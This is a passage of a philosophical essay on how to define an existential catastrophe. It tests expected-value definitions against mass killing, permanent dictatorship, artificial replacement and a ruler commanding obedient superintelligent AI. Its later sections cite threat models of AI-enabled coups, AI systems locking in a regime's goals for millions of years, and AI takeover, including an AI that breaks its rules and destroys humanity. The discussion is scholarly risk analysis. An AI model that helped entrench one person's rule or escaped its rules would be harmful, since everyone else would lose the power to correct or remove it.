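Greaves's test uses expected value, so it also needs probabilities. Suppose humanity now has a 50% chance of a good future containing $10^{16}$ lives, and any other future is worth no more than extinction. The expected value is then $5 \times 10^{15}$ lives. If the ten thousand survivors are exactly as likely to bring about the good future as humanity is now, the killing of everyone else removes eight billion lives from this total, or 0.00016%. The loss also includes people who are never born while the population regrows. If the population grows at 1% a year and would otherwise have stayed at eight billion, that is about a hundred billion people. Including them brings the loss to only about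 0.002% of the expected value, while the test requires a loss of 50% or 90%.

Now suppose that people who would kill everyone else make worse founders, and that the chance of a good future drops from 50% to 20%. Expected value then falls by 60%, so the killing is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a 50% loss of expected value, but not if it is 90%. The eight billion deaths account for less than three millionths of the loss.

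| Chance of a good future after the killing | Change in expected value | Existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold? | At the 90% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | −92% | yes | yes |
| 20% | −60% | yes | no |
| 30% | −40% | no | no |
| 50% | −0.002% | no | no |
| 100% | +100% | no | no |

The same number of people die in every row. In the last row, the killing doubles expected value, so it qualifies as an existential eucatastrophe. On the total view, with the unborn included, the killing leaves expected value unchanged if it raises the chance of a good future by just over a thousandth of a percentage point, and any larger increase makes it an improvement.

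Bostrom used the same arithmetic to argue for preventing disasters. On his lowest figure, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. He added that one might therefore think saving a billion people matters less for their own sake than for its effect on existential risk, whether it raises or lowers that risk. He did not recommend killing anyone, but on this arithmetic eighty such cuts would make up for the loss of the eight billion lives.

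### The complaint that the definition has failed

Many people would think a definition is bad if it gives little weight to the death of almost everyone. In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory* (2021), Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods similarly objected that Bostrom's original scheme treats the annihilation of several American Indian nations as a local matter, and leaves out slavery, the world wars and the Black Death because humanity as a whole could recover. They found this callous, and thought it set the threshold too high for the concept to be useful.

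Schuster and Woods also argued that genocide already meets Bostrom's own definition, an argument he would find harder to set aside. People who commit genocide want to remake the human condition permanently, by eliminating some ways of being human and imposing another under their own rules. Schuster and Woods thought that this permanently limits what humanity can become. That is debatable for a single genocide, since other peoples go on developing in their own ways, but much more convincing when ten thousand people kill everyone else. The world has about seven thousand living languages, and a group drawn from one company or army would speak a few dozen of them. Most religions and legal traditions would survive only in the killers' archives. Anyone who thinks that the best futures would draw on many cultures therefore has reason to say that humanity's potential has shrunk, even on the inclusive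 reading.

However, this is a reason to care about variety, and the killers could partly address it by choosing the ten thousand survivors from every part of the world, though that would hardly satisfy the people who made the complaint.

Torres rejects the goal itself. In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres quotes Yudkowsky's remark about keeping a viable reproductive population, which ends by saying there would still be a chance of reaching the stars someday. Torres answers that it would be no moral catastrophe if the $10^{58}$ digital people of some longtermist forecasts never existed, and that most people would agree. If Torres is right, the prospect of creating those people can't outweigh eight billion deaths. But anyone who accepts this argument also gives up the usual reason for treating extinction as far worse than other disasters.

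### A terrible wrong under another name

A defender of the definition can reply that it was never meant to list the worst things people can do. Bostrom wrote that an existential catastrophe need not, by definition, be bad all things considered. He counted every premature extinction as one, though some theories of value might rate a few of them as fairly benign. By the same reasoning, the defender can call what the ten thousand do monstrous, and call it murder or genocide, without calling it an existential catastrophe.

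This reply becomes more precise if we separate Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres 2025) draws this distinction, much as philosophers separate dying from being dead, as part of what Torres calls existential ethics, the study of whether human extinction would be bad or wrong. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct is bad if it makes people suffer or ends their lives early against their will. On what Torres calls equivalence views, nothing else about extinction is bad. On further-loss views, Being Extinct is also bad, because of the happiness, science or art that never comes about. Pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct would be better than carrying on, although most of them condemn any violent way of bringing it about.

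Torres illustrates the disagreement with a graph that plots how bad a catastrophe is against the share of people who die. The line climbs steadily to 100%, where it levels off on an equivalence view and jumps on a further-loss view. The jump is enormous for someone who agrees with Parfit about the last 1%, and definitions based on the long future mostly measure this jump. The ten thousand kill 99.9999% of people, which puts the catastrophe near the top of the climb but before the jump. An equivalence theorist, which Torres is with some qualifications, would say this is almost exactly as bad as killing everyone.

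*Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) also lists as a key idea that catastrophes that cause extinction differ in kind, not just in degree, from those that don't. This fits a little awkwardly with an equivalence view, but Torres does describe one way in which the dying itself could differ. People often comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world, and in a real extinction they couldn't. The victims of the ten thousand would at least know that some people would survive, though they would probably take little comfort in who those people were.

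So one can condemn the killers completely and still not call the result an "existential catastrophe". Whether this is good enough depends on how people use the term, and many use it to decide what to work on. Bostrom proposed a rule called maxipok, under which people acting out of general concern for humankind should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The civilisation of the ten thousand is an OK outcome. If they expected everyone else to ruin the future and were sure that they themselves would not, then by maxipok alone they should go ahead with the killing. Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb and said there are clearly other moral ends, so he can consistently forbid the killing, but only by appealing to those ends. A funder who ranks projects only by how much existential risk they remove would not consider them.

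### Whether such people would build a good future

People willing to kill eight billion others could still build a flourishing civilisation, but their willingness to kill makes a terrible one more likely. In the example above, the chance of a good future has to fall from 50% to below 25% to reach the lower threshold, and to below 5% to reach the higher one. A fall to below 25% is quite plausible, because the founders would all know what their neighbours were capable of and would have good reason to fear one another.

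But a billion years is some thirty million generations, so the founders' characters might not matter for long unless they found a way to make their values permanent. A founding crime also need not ruin everything after it. For example, many of the people who now live on the land of the destroyed American Indian nations are prosperous and free. And not all of the ten thousand need be murderers, since some could be children and others might only have kept quiet about a vaccine.

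Even if the prediction is right, it is an odd reason to call the killing an existential catastrophe. The killing would count as one because the killers' descendants may live badly. If good evidence appeared that those descendants would do well, we would have to withdraw the verdict, even though the same eight billion people would have been killed.

Utilitarians have faced this problem before. Writing in *Inquiry*, Knutsson (2019) examined the objection that a moral theory implies someone should kill everyone. Critics usually raise it against negative utilitarianism, whose only aim is to reduce suffering. Knutsson argued that traditional utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, is at least as vulnerable. In a case he called Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill all humans and replace them with new beings whose total well-being would be slightly greater, and traditional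 utilitarianism implies that this would be right. Dale Jamieson had described a similar "replacement argument" in 1984, but Knutsson found that academics had barely mentioned it since. The main difference between Knutsson's case and that of the ten thousand is that the ten thousand's replacements for humanity come from their own families.

Knutsson considered two defences that bear on this case. The first is that killing everyone would hardly ever be the best option in practice, because a utilitarian has strong tactical reasons to compromise with other people and a failed plan could destroy the future it was meant to secure. He left open how often this is true. The second is that a good utilitarian would develop a character that rules out such acts, partly because other people can sense when someone lacks one. He found this unsatisfactory, because the killing would still be right under the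 theory whenever it had the best results. He also thought that if killing everyone ever were right, it would probably be best for somebody, such as a president, a dictator or a corporate leader, to be prepared to do it. People in those positions are also the most likely to be among the ten thousand.

### Changing what counts as valuable

To make the deaths themselves decide the matter, one has to change $V$, the measure of value in Greaves's test. Counting only people who are already alive would be enough, but a more moderate view counts everyone and gives the living extra weight. Let each person now alive count as much as $w$ future people. If the chance of a good future stays at 50%, the killing is an existential catastrophe when

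$$\frac{8\times10^{9}\,w}{8\times10^{9}\,w+5\times10^{15}}>\alpha$$

$w$ has to be more than 625,000 if $\alpha$ is 50%, and more than 5.6 million if $\alpha$ is 90%. Hardly anyone who says that we owe more to the living than to the unborn has numbers this large in mind. An ordinary degree of partiality therefore doesn't change the verdict, and only a view that gives extra future lives little or no value will.

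Some philosophers hold such person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. Torres cites Jan Narveson, who concluded that we have no duty to keep humanity going, and that nothing bad would happen if everyone freely chose to have no children. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". A person-affecting $V$ also has the strange consequence that any disaster that took away half of the life remaining to people now alive would be an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold, even if the world recovered fully within a century.

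A person-affecting definition also conflicts with the requirement that the loss be permanent. Greaves suggested one way to understand permanence, on which a large fraction of the value still to come must be missing at every later date. Everyone now alive will be dead in 150 years whatever happens, so no loss to them can be permanent in this sense. If $V$ is strictly person-affecting, even extinction is not a permanent loss. Someone who wants a person-affecting definition would have to drop or replace the permanence requirement.

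Rejecting the total view is not enough to make the deaths count. The philosopher Johann Frick thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake and that we have reason to keep it flourishing. He points out that people can cherish a thing without wanting more instances of it. Ten thousand thriving people may preserve all of humanity's value if that value belongs to humanity as a whole, but the killing destroys nearly all of it if each human being has it separately. Finneron-Burns argues that Frick's point about instances works for individual humans but makes little sense for humanity, of which there is only one.

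Rights are even harder to include in a sum. Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, roughly, an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns concluded in earlier work, which Torres quotes, that on this theory extinction would not be wrong if allowing it did no involuntary harm to the interests of people alive now. Harm to those interests would be almost the only effect of a principle that allowed ten thousand people to kill everyone else, so contractualists can condemn the killing without considering anyone's descendants. But $V$ measures how good an outcome is, not whether an act is wrong.

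One could build rights into $V$. Greaves accepts in principle that a large enough loss of some value other than welfare could count as an existential catastrophe. In the example, each murder would have to count as much as the loss of about 312,500 lives to reach the 50% threshold. If instead no number of happy lives can outweigh a murder, a single murder becomes an existential catastrophe.

An appeal to rights also makes the verdict depend on who caused the deaths. Suppose an asteroid is coming, there is room underground for ten thousand people, and everyone agrees to a fair lottery for the places. Eight billion people die, but nobody violates anyone's rights. It would still be natural to call this a catastrophe for humanity, which suggests that the majority reading is appealing more because of the deaths than because of any violation of rights.

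Giving weight to equality in $V$ helps less than one might expect. If $V$ compares people who are alive at the same time, the killing probably makes the world more equal, because nearly everyone, including the poor, has died. If $V$ compares whole lives, the victims are among the worst off, but they make up less than one in a million of all the people who will ever live. Knutsson expected the same difficulty for prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

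### Replacing people with better-off artificial beings

The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that once we can make artificial people with much better lives than ours, we should arrange for our species to end and leave the resources to them. Nobody would have to die early for this to happen. He assumed that people will be able to build artificial minds with every morally relevant capacity that humans have, and without our worst traits, such as cruelty and bodies that wear out. These artificial people could live much better than we do and use fewer resources. Many people accept that we should not improve our own lives when doing so harms future generations far more. Shiller could find no good reason to accept this and reject its counterpart, that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when we would give up comparatively little.

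Under Shiller's proposal, humanity would have artificial children in place of natural ones, or would shrink a little with each generation, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He ruled out forcing this on anyone or asking anyone to commit suicide. He did not claim that we have a strict duty to do it, or that anyone should stop people from having natural children. He also allowed for keeping a "token number" of humans in small communities for diversity.

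Defenders of the inclusive reading who count artificial successors as part of humanity, as Bostrom and Ord do, have to say that Shiller's future is not an existential catastrophe, and that it is a large gain if the new lives are as good as he expects. They then cannot object to the ten thousand merely because new people have replaced the old. The two cases differ in the use of force, which the definition does not mention. Shiller had to exclude force explicitly, because eight billion deaths are a comparatively low cost when set against $10^{16}$ better lives. He read the condition about cost more strictly and required that humans be able to die out in relative comfort.

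Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill have used "human" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, biological or not. According to Torres, this usage implies that humanity would survive even if a superintelligent AI of that kind killed every member of our species. The event would be "more like genocide than omnicide" (the murder of everyone).

Finneron-Burns requires human bodies, which excludes Shiller's successors and the superintelligent AI but not the ten thousand, whose descendants are fully human.

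Shiller acknowledged that readers might take his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, and he listed three possible objections. It may be impossible to create artificial minds or to know that we have done so, humans may have some value that nothing else could replace, or we may owe little to future generations. The first two objections don't apply to the ten thousand, who have ordinary children. The third applies to both cases, but Shiller called it an extreme view with few adherents.

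The majority reading also has trouble with Shiller's proposal. Everyone in it lives a full life and takes part in the decision, so the broad population does well until it dies out. Whether that counts as a catastrophe depends on whether the artificial successors belong to humanity, which a rule about numbers cannot settle.

### How the ending comes about

Shiller's peaceful replacement and the massacre might lead to equally good futures, in which case any difference between them lies in how those futures come about. In *Not all extinctions are equal*, Akova (2026) compares ten ways humanity could end and argues that writers on existential risk have paid too little attention to the process. He considers how much people suffer, whether they consent, whether anyone intends the outcome, whether those who decide have a legitimate right to, and whether the ending is reversible. The table gives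 his ratings for five of the ten, all of them irreversible.

| Ending | Suffering | Consent | Intended | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system breaks its rules and accidentally destroys humanity | high | no | no | no |
| Democracies go to war and events get out of hand | high | no | no | partly |
| The last few people choose sterilisation, and it works as planned | low | yes | yes | yes |
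| A small, powerful group gasses everyone, itself included | none | no | yes | no |
| Everyone chooses to move into a digital paradise | none | yes | yes | yes |

In the fourth case, which Akova calls "Oligarchic Intervention", oligarchs release an odourless gas that kills instantly. If they stay indoors, this becomes the case of the ten thousand, and none of the ratings changes. On the inclusive reading, the oligarchs cause an existential catastrophe if they die with their victims, but not if they save themselves and raise happy families.

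The gas causes no suffering, so whether it harms its victims depends on whether death itself is a harm. Torres notes that equivalence theorists may disagree about instant, painless extinction, depending on whether they accept Epicurus's view that death does not harm the person who dies. For someone who accepts it, the gas may do its victims no harm, and any remaining objection has to rest on consent and legitimacy.

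Akova thinks that how people define existential catastrophe depends on how much these features matter to them. For example, some people might say that nothing can be an existential catastrophe if those affected agreed to it. That condition could only exclude cases. To count the case of the ten thousand as an existential catastrophe, one would have to say that killing enough people without their consent is sufficient, whatever happens afterwards, and Akova does not claim this.

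He also leaves open how much weight each feature should have, and whether the value of the process and the value of extinction can be combined at all. If they can, and the future holds $10^{16}$ lives, consent and legitimacy would need the same enormous weights as rights did. Otherwise, a single test of expected value cannot capture both, and anyone assessing the ten thousand would have to describe the state of the future separately from what they did to everyone else.

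## A permanent dictatorship in which most people live badly

Now suppose that the ten thousand kill nobody. They gain control of every army, police force and computer network in the world, and nobody can ever remove them. They live very well while everyone else works for them in poverty and fear, and so do later generations, for as long as there are people.

People disagree about this case much less than about the massacre. On the majority reading, the takeover is an existential catastrophe because the broad population permanently loses almost everything. On the inclusive reading, humanity has survived, but the takeover is still an existential catastrophe because humanity's future is worth very little. Greaves expected a permanent oppressive regime to count even for people who doubt that extinction would be very bad. That is plausible, since the victims are people living wretched lives rather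 than people who never come to exist.

However, one verdict depends on who lives badly and the other on how much the whole future is worth, so they differ if the rulers live well enough, or become numerous enough, to make up for everyone else.

### Shrieks and enforced dystopias

In 2002, Bostrom classified dictatorships by what they do with technology. A regime that halts progress is a crunch, such as a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and uses surveillance or mind control to protect itself from insurrection. If technology advances but the regime wastes the results, the outcome is a shriek. One example is an intolerant world government, "based perhaps on mistaken religious or ethical convictions", that realises only a very small part of the good a posthuman world could contain. Bostrom suggested that a small group could form such a government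 by selecting the goals of the first superintelligent AI. In another shriek, a human mind copied into a computer becomes far more intelligent than everyone else, stops others from doing the same, and rules alone. The world then reflects one egoist's preferences, which Bostrom said would in the worst case be "worse than worthless".

These examples count as existential disasters regardless of how the subjects live. Bostrom's model for the crunch is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where most people are content. He counted such regimes as existential disasters because they would prevent good things from ever existing, and he acknowledged that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. A regime that keeps nearly everyone miserable would qualify under almost any view of what is desirable.

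His grid of risks comes closer to the point of view of the dictatorship's subjects. In it, a life sentence in prison counts as terminal for a person, as permanent enslavement does for a people. Enslaving all but ten thousand of us would be about as close to "global and terminal" as a disaster that benefits some people can be. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted only a decade would be horrible but "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover.

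Ord would call a permanent dictatorship an unrecoverable dystopia. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, says he divided these into three kinds by how many people want them. An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants. The entry takes its example from the blogger Scott Alexander, who describes a society where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks the rules. Everyone hates the system, but nobody can safely be the first to stop. A desired dystopia is one that most people want, though it may lack value for a reason they fail to see. For example, people might hand everything over to machines that turn out not to be conscious. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest, as the ten thousand do.

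*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes Ord's account of the enforced kind. He thought Hitler and Stalin had shown that a regime can grow into an imperial superpower while keeping extreme control over its citizens. He was unsure whether either aimed to rule the world or had the means to make his rule last. He expected AI to help future regimes monitor everything that happens in public, though he noted that the internet and encrypted messages also help rebels.

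Ord's standard for permanence is looser than the word "unrecoverable" suggests. A regime meets the standard if, when it ends, humanity has become much more likely to collapse or die out than to fulfil its potential. The regime need not be inescapable or last for millions of years. If all our chances are still open when it ends, it was a dark age rather than an existential catastrophe. A tyranny could therefore last ten thousand years, or some three hundred generations, and still be a dark age.

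### What could make such a regime last

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote a chapter called "The Totalitarian Threat" for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan observed that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's thousand-year Reich fell in less than thirteen years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan asked whether this was inherent in totalitarianism or a lucky accident from which future dictators could learn.

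Caplan thought that whether a dictatorship lasts depends mainly on succession. A regime that competes with freer countries has to let its future leaders learn about them, or it falls dangerously far behind. But leaders who know how people live elsewhere may lose faith in the system. A world government would not face this dilemma, because there would be no other countries to compete with or learn about. Caplan therefore thought the main political danger was movement towards world government, and the main technological danger was anything that made succession easier.

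Genetics is one such technology. In a passage reprinted in Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, he suggested that a party could use genetic tests to exclude people disposed to critical thinking, or that a state could breed loyal citizens and raise them in state orphanages. If the breeding worked well enough, most people would come to want the regime, which would turn what Ord calls an enforced dystopia into a desired one.

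On Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. A later version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also quotes his conditional estimates of 25% if the number of independent countries falls to one and 0.1% if the number does not fall. Caplan warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could lead people to accept a world government. A reader of the 2005 post replied that a world state would lack the foreign enemy that would-be despots usually need as an excuse.

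80,000 Hours roughly estimates the chance of a permanent dictatorship arising in the next century at about 0.3%. It multiplied a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that somebody then attempts it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. It takes the possibility seriously mainly because AI could solve the succession problem. A dictator could put an AI system in charge of the army and the police, instruct it to pursue the same goals forever, and use backup copies and error correction to keep those goals from changing.

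The forum post *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* expresses doubt that any such system could survive for more than a hundred generations, because bad marriages and accidents of inheritance soon ruin the plans of dynasties. This objection is reasonable for a hereditary monarchy but has less force against a regime that hands power to software. A reply to the post points out that a regime might also use genetic engineering to make its subjects docile.

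Even a regime that lasted a thousand years might not be an existential catastrophe. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years, a thousand years is a millionth of that time. Caplan's 5% is therefore not an estimate of existential risk, although the older version of the 80,000 Hours profile described it as the risk of "perpetual totalitarianism".

### A regime that only its leaders know is permanent

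In Greaves's Secret Lock-in case, the public still hopes to overthrow a regime that only the inner core knows is permanent. Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the permanent regime 5, and extinction 0. On the public's evidence, there is a 60% chance of restoring a free future, so the expected value of the future is 62. If the truth then leaks out, conditioning on the leak lowers the expected value to 5, a loss of 92%, which would make the leak an existential catastrophe at either of Greaves's thresholds.

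She preferred counterfactual imaging because it counts only the leak's effects. Under this method, expected value stays at 62, and the evidence is misleading in 60% of the cases one has to imagine. She conceded that calling the leak an existential catastrophe might do no practical harm, since anything people did to avoid bad news about the regime would also make good news less likely. But her approach gives the more natural answer, because otherwise the censors who kept the secret could claim to be preventing an existential catastrophe.

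It is harder to say whether the takeover itself counts, because the answer depends on whose evidence we use. Suppose the future was worth 100 beforehand. On the public's evidence, a takeover by this dictatorship lowers expected value to 62, which is too small a drop to count at either threshold. On the inner core's evidence, it lowers expected value to 5, which is enough to count at both. Greaves wanted the takeover to count even if people could reasonably go on expecting recovery for ever. We could secure this by describing the event more fully, as a takeover by a regime that nobody can remove, or by using objective chances, which do not depend on what anybody knows.

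Greaves's own definition is relative to the evidence of whoever is judging, and she mentions in a footnote that one could perhaps use the evidence of "humanity as a whole". It is hard to say what that evidence is in Secret Lock-in. If it includes everything that any human knows, then it includes the fact that humanity is trapped, even though nearly everyone still has hope.

Her definition also works badly for catastrophes that have already happened. Suppose a regime took permanent control in 2010 and everyone has known this since. The takeover does not change humanity's prospects as judged on the evidence of 2023, because that evidence already includes it. Greaves suggested judging such an event on the evidence people had before it happened. Somebody born three centuries into the dictatorship could then call the takeover an existential catastrophe, even though the prospects have been equally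 bleak throughout their life.

### A small chance of overthrow

Greaves's case Dictatorship with Narrow Escape Hatch involves no secret, and the regime has a 1% chance of being overthrown. With the same values as before, the takeover reduces the expected value of the future to 5.95. This is a loss of 94%, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe at both thresholds.

After the takeover, the best possible future is still worth 100, which is why Greaves would not equate potential with the value of the best possible future. She added that potential in that sense might never shrink, because nothing becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity exactly as it was.

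Dictatorships also show why she rejected a definition based on the best course open to humanity. Because the rulers are human too, that course would include their resignation. By that definition, humanity could keep its full potential for a billion years under rulers who could resign at any time but never did.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord said that losing the last hope of escape would be a further existential catastrophe. Whether it would be depends on how bad life under the regime is. Losing that hope lowers expected value by only 16%, from 5.95 to 5. The loss would reach even the 50% threshold only if a future under the regime were worth less than about one hundredth of a free one, because the hope of escape would then make up most of the remaining expected value.

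### How well the rulers would have to live

The value of 5 for life under the regime was based on the assumption that the rulers' happiness adds little to the total. To see when it would add a lot, suppose that 10,000 people each have a welfare of 10, for a total of 100,000. One of them seizes power, and the welfare of the other 9,999 falls to 1. Suppose also that every later generation would have been like the first but now follows the new pattern, so the share of value lost is the same over the whole future as in one generation.

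If the ruler's welfare doubles to 20, the total is 10,019 and about 90% of the value is lost. The ruler would need a welfare of 40,001 to limit the loss to half, and 90,001, about nine thousand times the original level, to keep the total unchanged.

(At the 90% threshold, the example falls just short of an existential catastrophe, because a drop from 10 to 1 is exactly 90% and the ruler is slightly better off than the subjects. If the subjects' welfare were 0.9, it would qualify.)

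The fewer rulers there are, the better each of them has to live. The table applies the same fall in welfare to a world of eight billion people.

| Number of rulers | People per ruler | Welfare each ruler needs to keep the loss to half | Welfare each ruler needs to leave the total unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 10,000 | 40,001 | 90,001 |
| 10,000 | 800,000 | 3.2 million | 7.2 million |
| 1 | 8 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |

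The total view and the majority reading therefore lead to almost the same conclusion if the rulers' happiness is anything like human happiness. The number of people the regime has to oppress is also roughly the same under both. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which a totalitarian government permanently entrenches itself in one large country. If its subjects' welfare falls from 10 to 1 and everyone else's stays at 10, the loss exceeds half of the total only when the regime controls more than about 56% of the world's people.

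In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described a being that could upset this agreement, a "utility monster" that gains far more welfare from whatever other people give up than they lose. Utilitarianism seems to imply that everyone should sacrifice themselves to the monster, and Nozick thought this counted against utilitarianism. Parfit replied that we cannot really imagine such a life, since it would have to be millions of times as good as the life of anyone we know.

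A human ruler is unlikely to live well enough to make up for the bad lives of their subjects. A second palace adds less to a ruler's welfare than the first, and a dictator has to worry about assassins. Living longer doesn't help either. A ruler who lived for 320,000 years at an ordinary level of welfare would have 4,000 times the total welfare of an ordinary 80-year life, but 4,000 generations of subjects would have lived badly in the meantime.

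A ruler whose mind runs on a computer is a more serious possibility. Bostrom noted that one could enhance a copied mind by running it faster. If it ran 4,000 times as fast as a brain, it could fit 4,000 lifetimes of experience into one of ours. If welfare depends on experienced time rather than clock time, this ruler would come very close to keeping the loss to half without being any happier from moment to moment than we are.

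But the same technology would probably have been available to a free society. If all 10,000 people could have had lives worth 40,001, their future would have been worth 400 million per generation, compared with 50,000 under the dictatorship. Even a 1% chance that a free society would have shared the technology is worth 4 million, eighty times as much as the dictatorship. So the monster keeps the takeover from being an existential catastrophe on the total view only if just one person, or very few, could ever live like that, perhaps because there is only enough computing power for one such mind. In that case, the takeover might even be an improvement on the total view. It would still be an existential catastrophe on the majority reading, since the other 9,999 are as badly off as before.

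A dictatorship could more easily make up the total by ruling more people. A hundred thousand people with a welfare of 1 add up to as much as ten thousand people with a welfare of 10. More generally, the total view implies that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. A regime that counts as an existential catastrophe could therefore stop counting as one if it oppressed ten times as many people at the same level of welfare.

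This works only while the subjects' lives are worth living. If their welfare is −1 instead of 1, each additional subject makes the total worse, and the world is worse than painless extinction if the ruler's welfare is below 9,999. Greaves's test then fails for anything that happens after the takeover. It compares the loss from an event with the loss from extinction, which is now negative, so even an event that makes no difference counts as an existential catastrophe.

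### Rulers who become the majority

Rulers can also restore total welfare by having many descendants. Suppose that each descendant has an ordinary welfare of 10, while the number of subjects stays at 9,999. With 4,001 descendants, the loss falls to half the original total, and with 9,001, the total is back to 100,000. The descendants are then only 47% of the population, so on the total view the loss disappears before the ruling family becomes the majority. At 1% growth a year, the family would outnumber its subjects in a little over 900 years.

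Greaves's test uses expected value, so it depends on what people could foresee at the time of the takeover. If they could foresee that the family would multiply and live happily for a billion years, the takeover was never an existential catastrophe on the total view, even when one person was oppressing 9,999. As with the monster, this assumes that a free population could not have grown in the same way. If it could have, the value of the future that the takeover destroyed includes that growth.

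The majority reading works better at first, because under it the takeover counts as a catastrophe whatever the family does later. It helps the subjects less nine centuries on, when most people are thriving members of the ruling family and the misery of the 9,999 subjects no longer determines how the broad population is doing.

With enough computers, digital rulers could copy themselves until they outnumbered everyone else, without waiting nine centuries. It is debatable whether thousands of identical copies of a dictator are thousands of people or one, and whether they are part of humanity. Bostrom's definition includes them as "Earth-originating intelligent life", but Finneron-Burns excludes them because they have no human bodies. On her account, the rulers' subjects are the only humans left, and humanity has ended because none of them flourishes.

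### Whether humanity has already ended

Finneron-Burns reached that conclusion about the simpler case of a world where everyone is wretched, which she called Hell on Earth. The cause might be a climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government.

She found two ways to understand the conclusion in Frick's view that we have reason to keep humanity flourishing. Flourishing may be part of what humanity is, so humanity ends when flourishing does, or it may be what makes humanity valuable, so humanity continues but is no longer worth preserving. On either reading, extinction might be no worse than Hell on Earth, and could even be better, since it would end the suffering. Her own definition uses the first reading.

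A dictatorship with human rulers is harder to judge, because ten thousand people are flourishing. They may support scientists and composers at court, so culture and discovery may continue. If it is enough that some humans flourish, humanity counts as surviving under this dictatorship. But it would no longer count as surviving if the rulers became as miserable as their subjects, even though nobody else's life had changed.

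Requiring most people to flourish avoids this, but it could imply that humanity did not exist for most of human history. Until the last two centuries or so, most people were very poor, many were enslaved or bound to the land, and a large share of children died young. Those lives may have been better than they seem now, in which case the implication would not follow.

A further difficulty arises if people can overthrow the dictatorship. If humanity ends when the regime takes over, and the subjects overthrow it forty years later, humanity would have to begin again, with many of the same people in it. It is more natural to say that humanity existed throughout and was living badly. This fits the second view, on which humanity loses its value and can regain it.

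Some people object to calling a dictatorship an "existential" catastrophe because everyone still exists. Greaves had some sympathy with them, but replied that the word could still refer to the existence of something, perhaps a flourishing future for humanity.

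## One ruler with obedient AI and a comfortable population

Now suppose the ruler is generous. One person commands superintelligent AI that does whatever they ask, and nobody can ever remove that person from power. The other eight billion people are healthy, safe and rich. They choose their own friends, work and religion, but they have no say in anything that affects the world as a whole, such as who may settle other planets or what kinds of artificial minds to create.

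A permanent dictatorship that makes nearly everyone miserable almost always counts as a catastrophe on both the majority and inclusive readings. If the population is comfortable, the verdict on the majority reading depends on whether it is about how people fare or who decides, because the broad population is thriving but has lost almost all its power to decide. On the inclusive reading, humanity has survived, and the verdict depends on what the ruler does with the future.

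Such a regime could count as an existential catastrophe for two reasons. The ruler may be likely to use the future badly, though evidence could overturn that prediction. Or shutting everyone else out of the decisions may be a great loss however well the ruler chooses, which is a value judgment that forecasts can't settle.

### A ruler who needs nobody

Even the harshest dictators have needed soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy going, so a regime is in trouble if enough of these people refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could remove this dependence, because AI systems that obey one person could do all these jobs. Strikes and civil disobedience would then achieve little, and the ruler could replace even the allies who had helped in the takeover.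 Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought such a takeover could happen in an established democracy, but that safeguards could make the risk very low.

Such a ruler might never have to give up power. Finnveden and two colleagues had already argued in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI-run institutions could faithfully pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

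A ruler who needs nobody's labour has no reason to work people hard, and could make them all rich at almost no cost. But people whose labour isn't needed have nothing to bargain with, so their comfort lasts only as long as the ruler chooses to provide it.

A comfortable population might not notice that it had lost its say. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a future in which the candidate who offers voters the nicest material benefits wins. People go along with this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else reads and believes. MacAskill described a more extreme possibility in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Once AI matches human abilities, most new minds will probably be artificial, so a ruler could design them to approve of the regime, and might be able to do the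 same with human children. A global dictatorship would then need no surveillance or secret police, because its subjects would never want to rebel.

### Whether a human ruler would be worse than an AI

People often count a takeover by a valueless superintelligent AI as an existential catastrophe even if it kills nobody, as MacAskill noted in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025). In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson tentatively concluded that a takeover by a human might be worse, even though at least one of us would be in charge. He called the piece a rough research note and had limited confidence in it.

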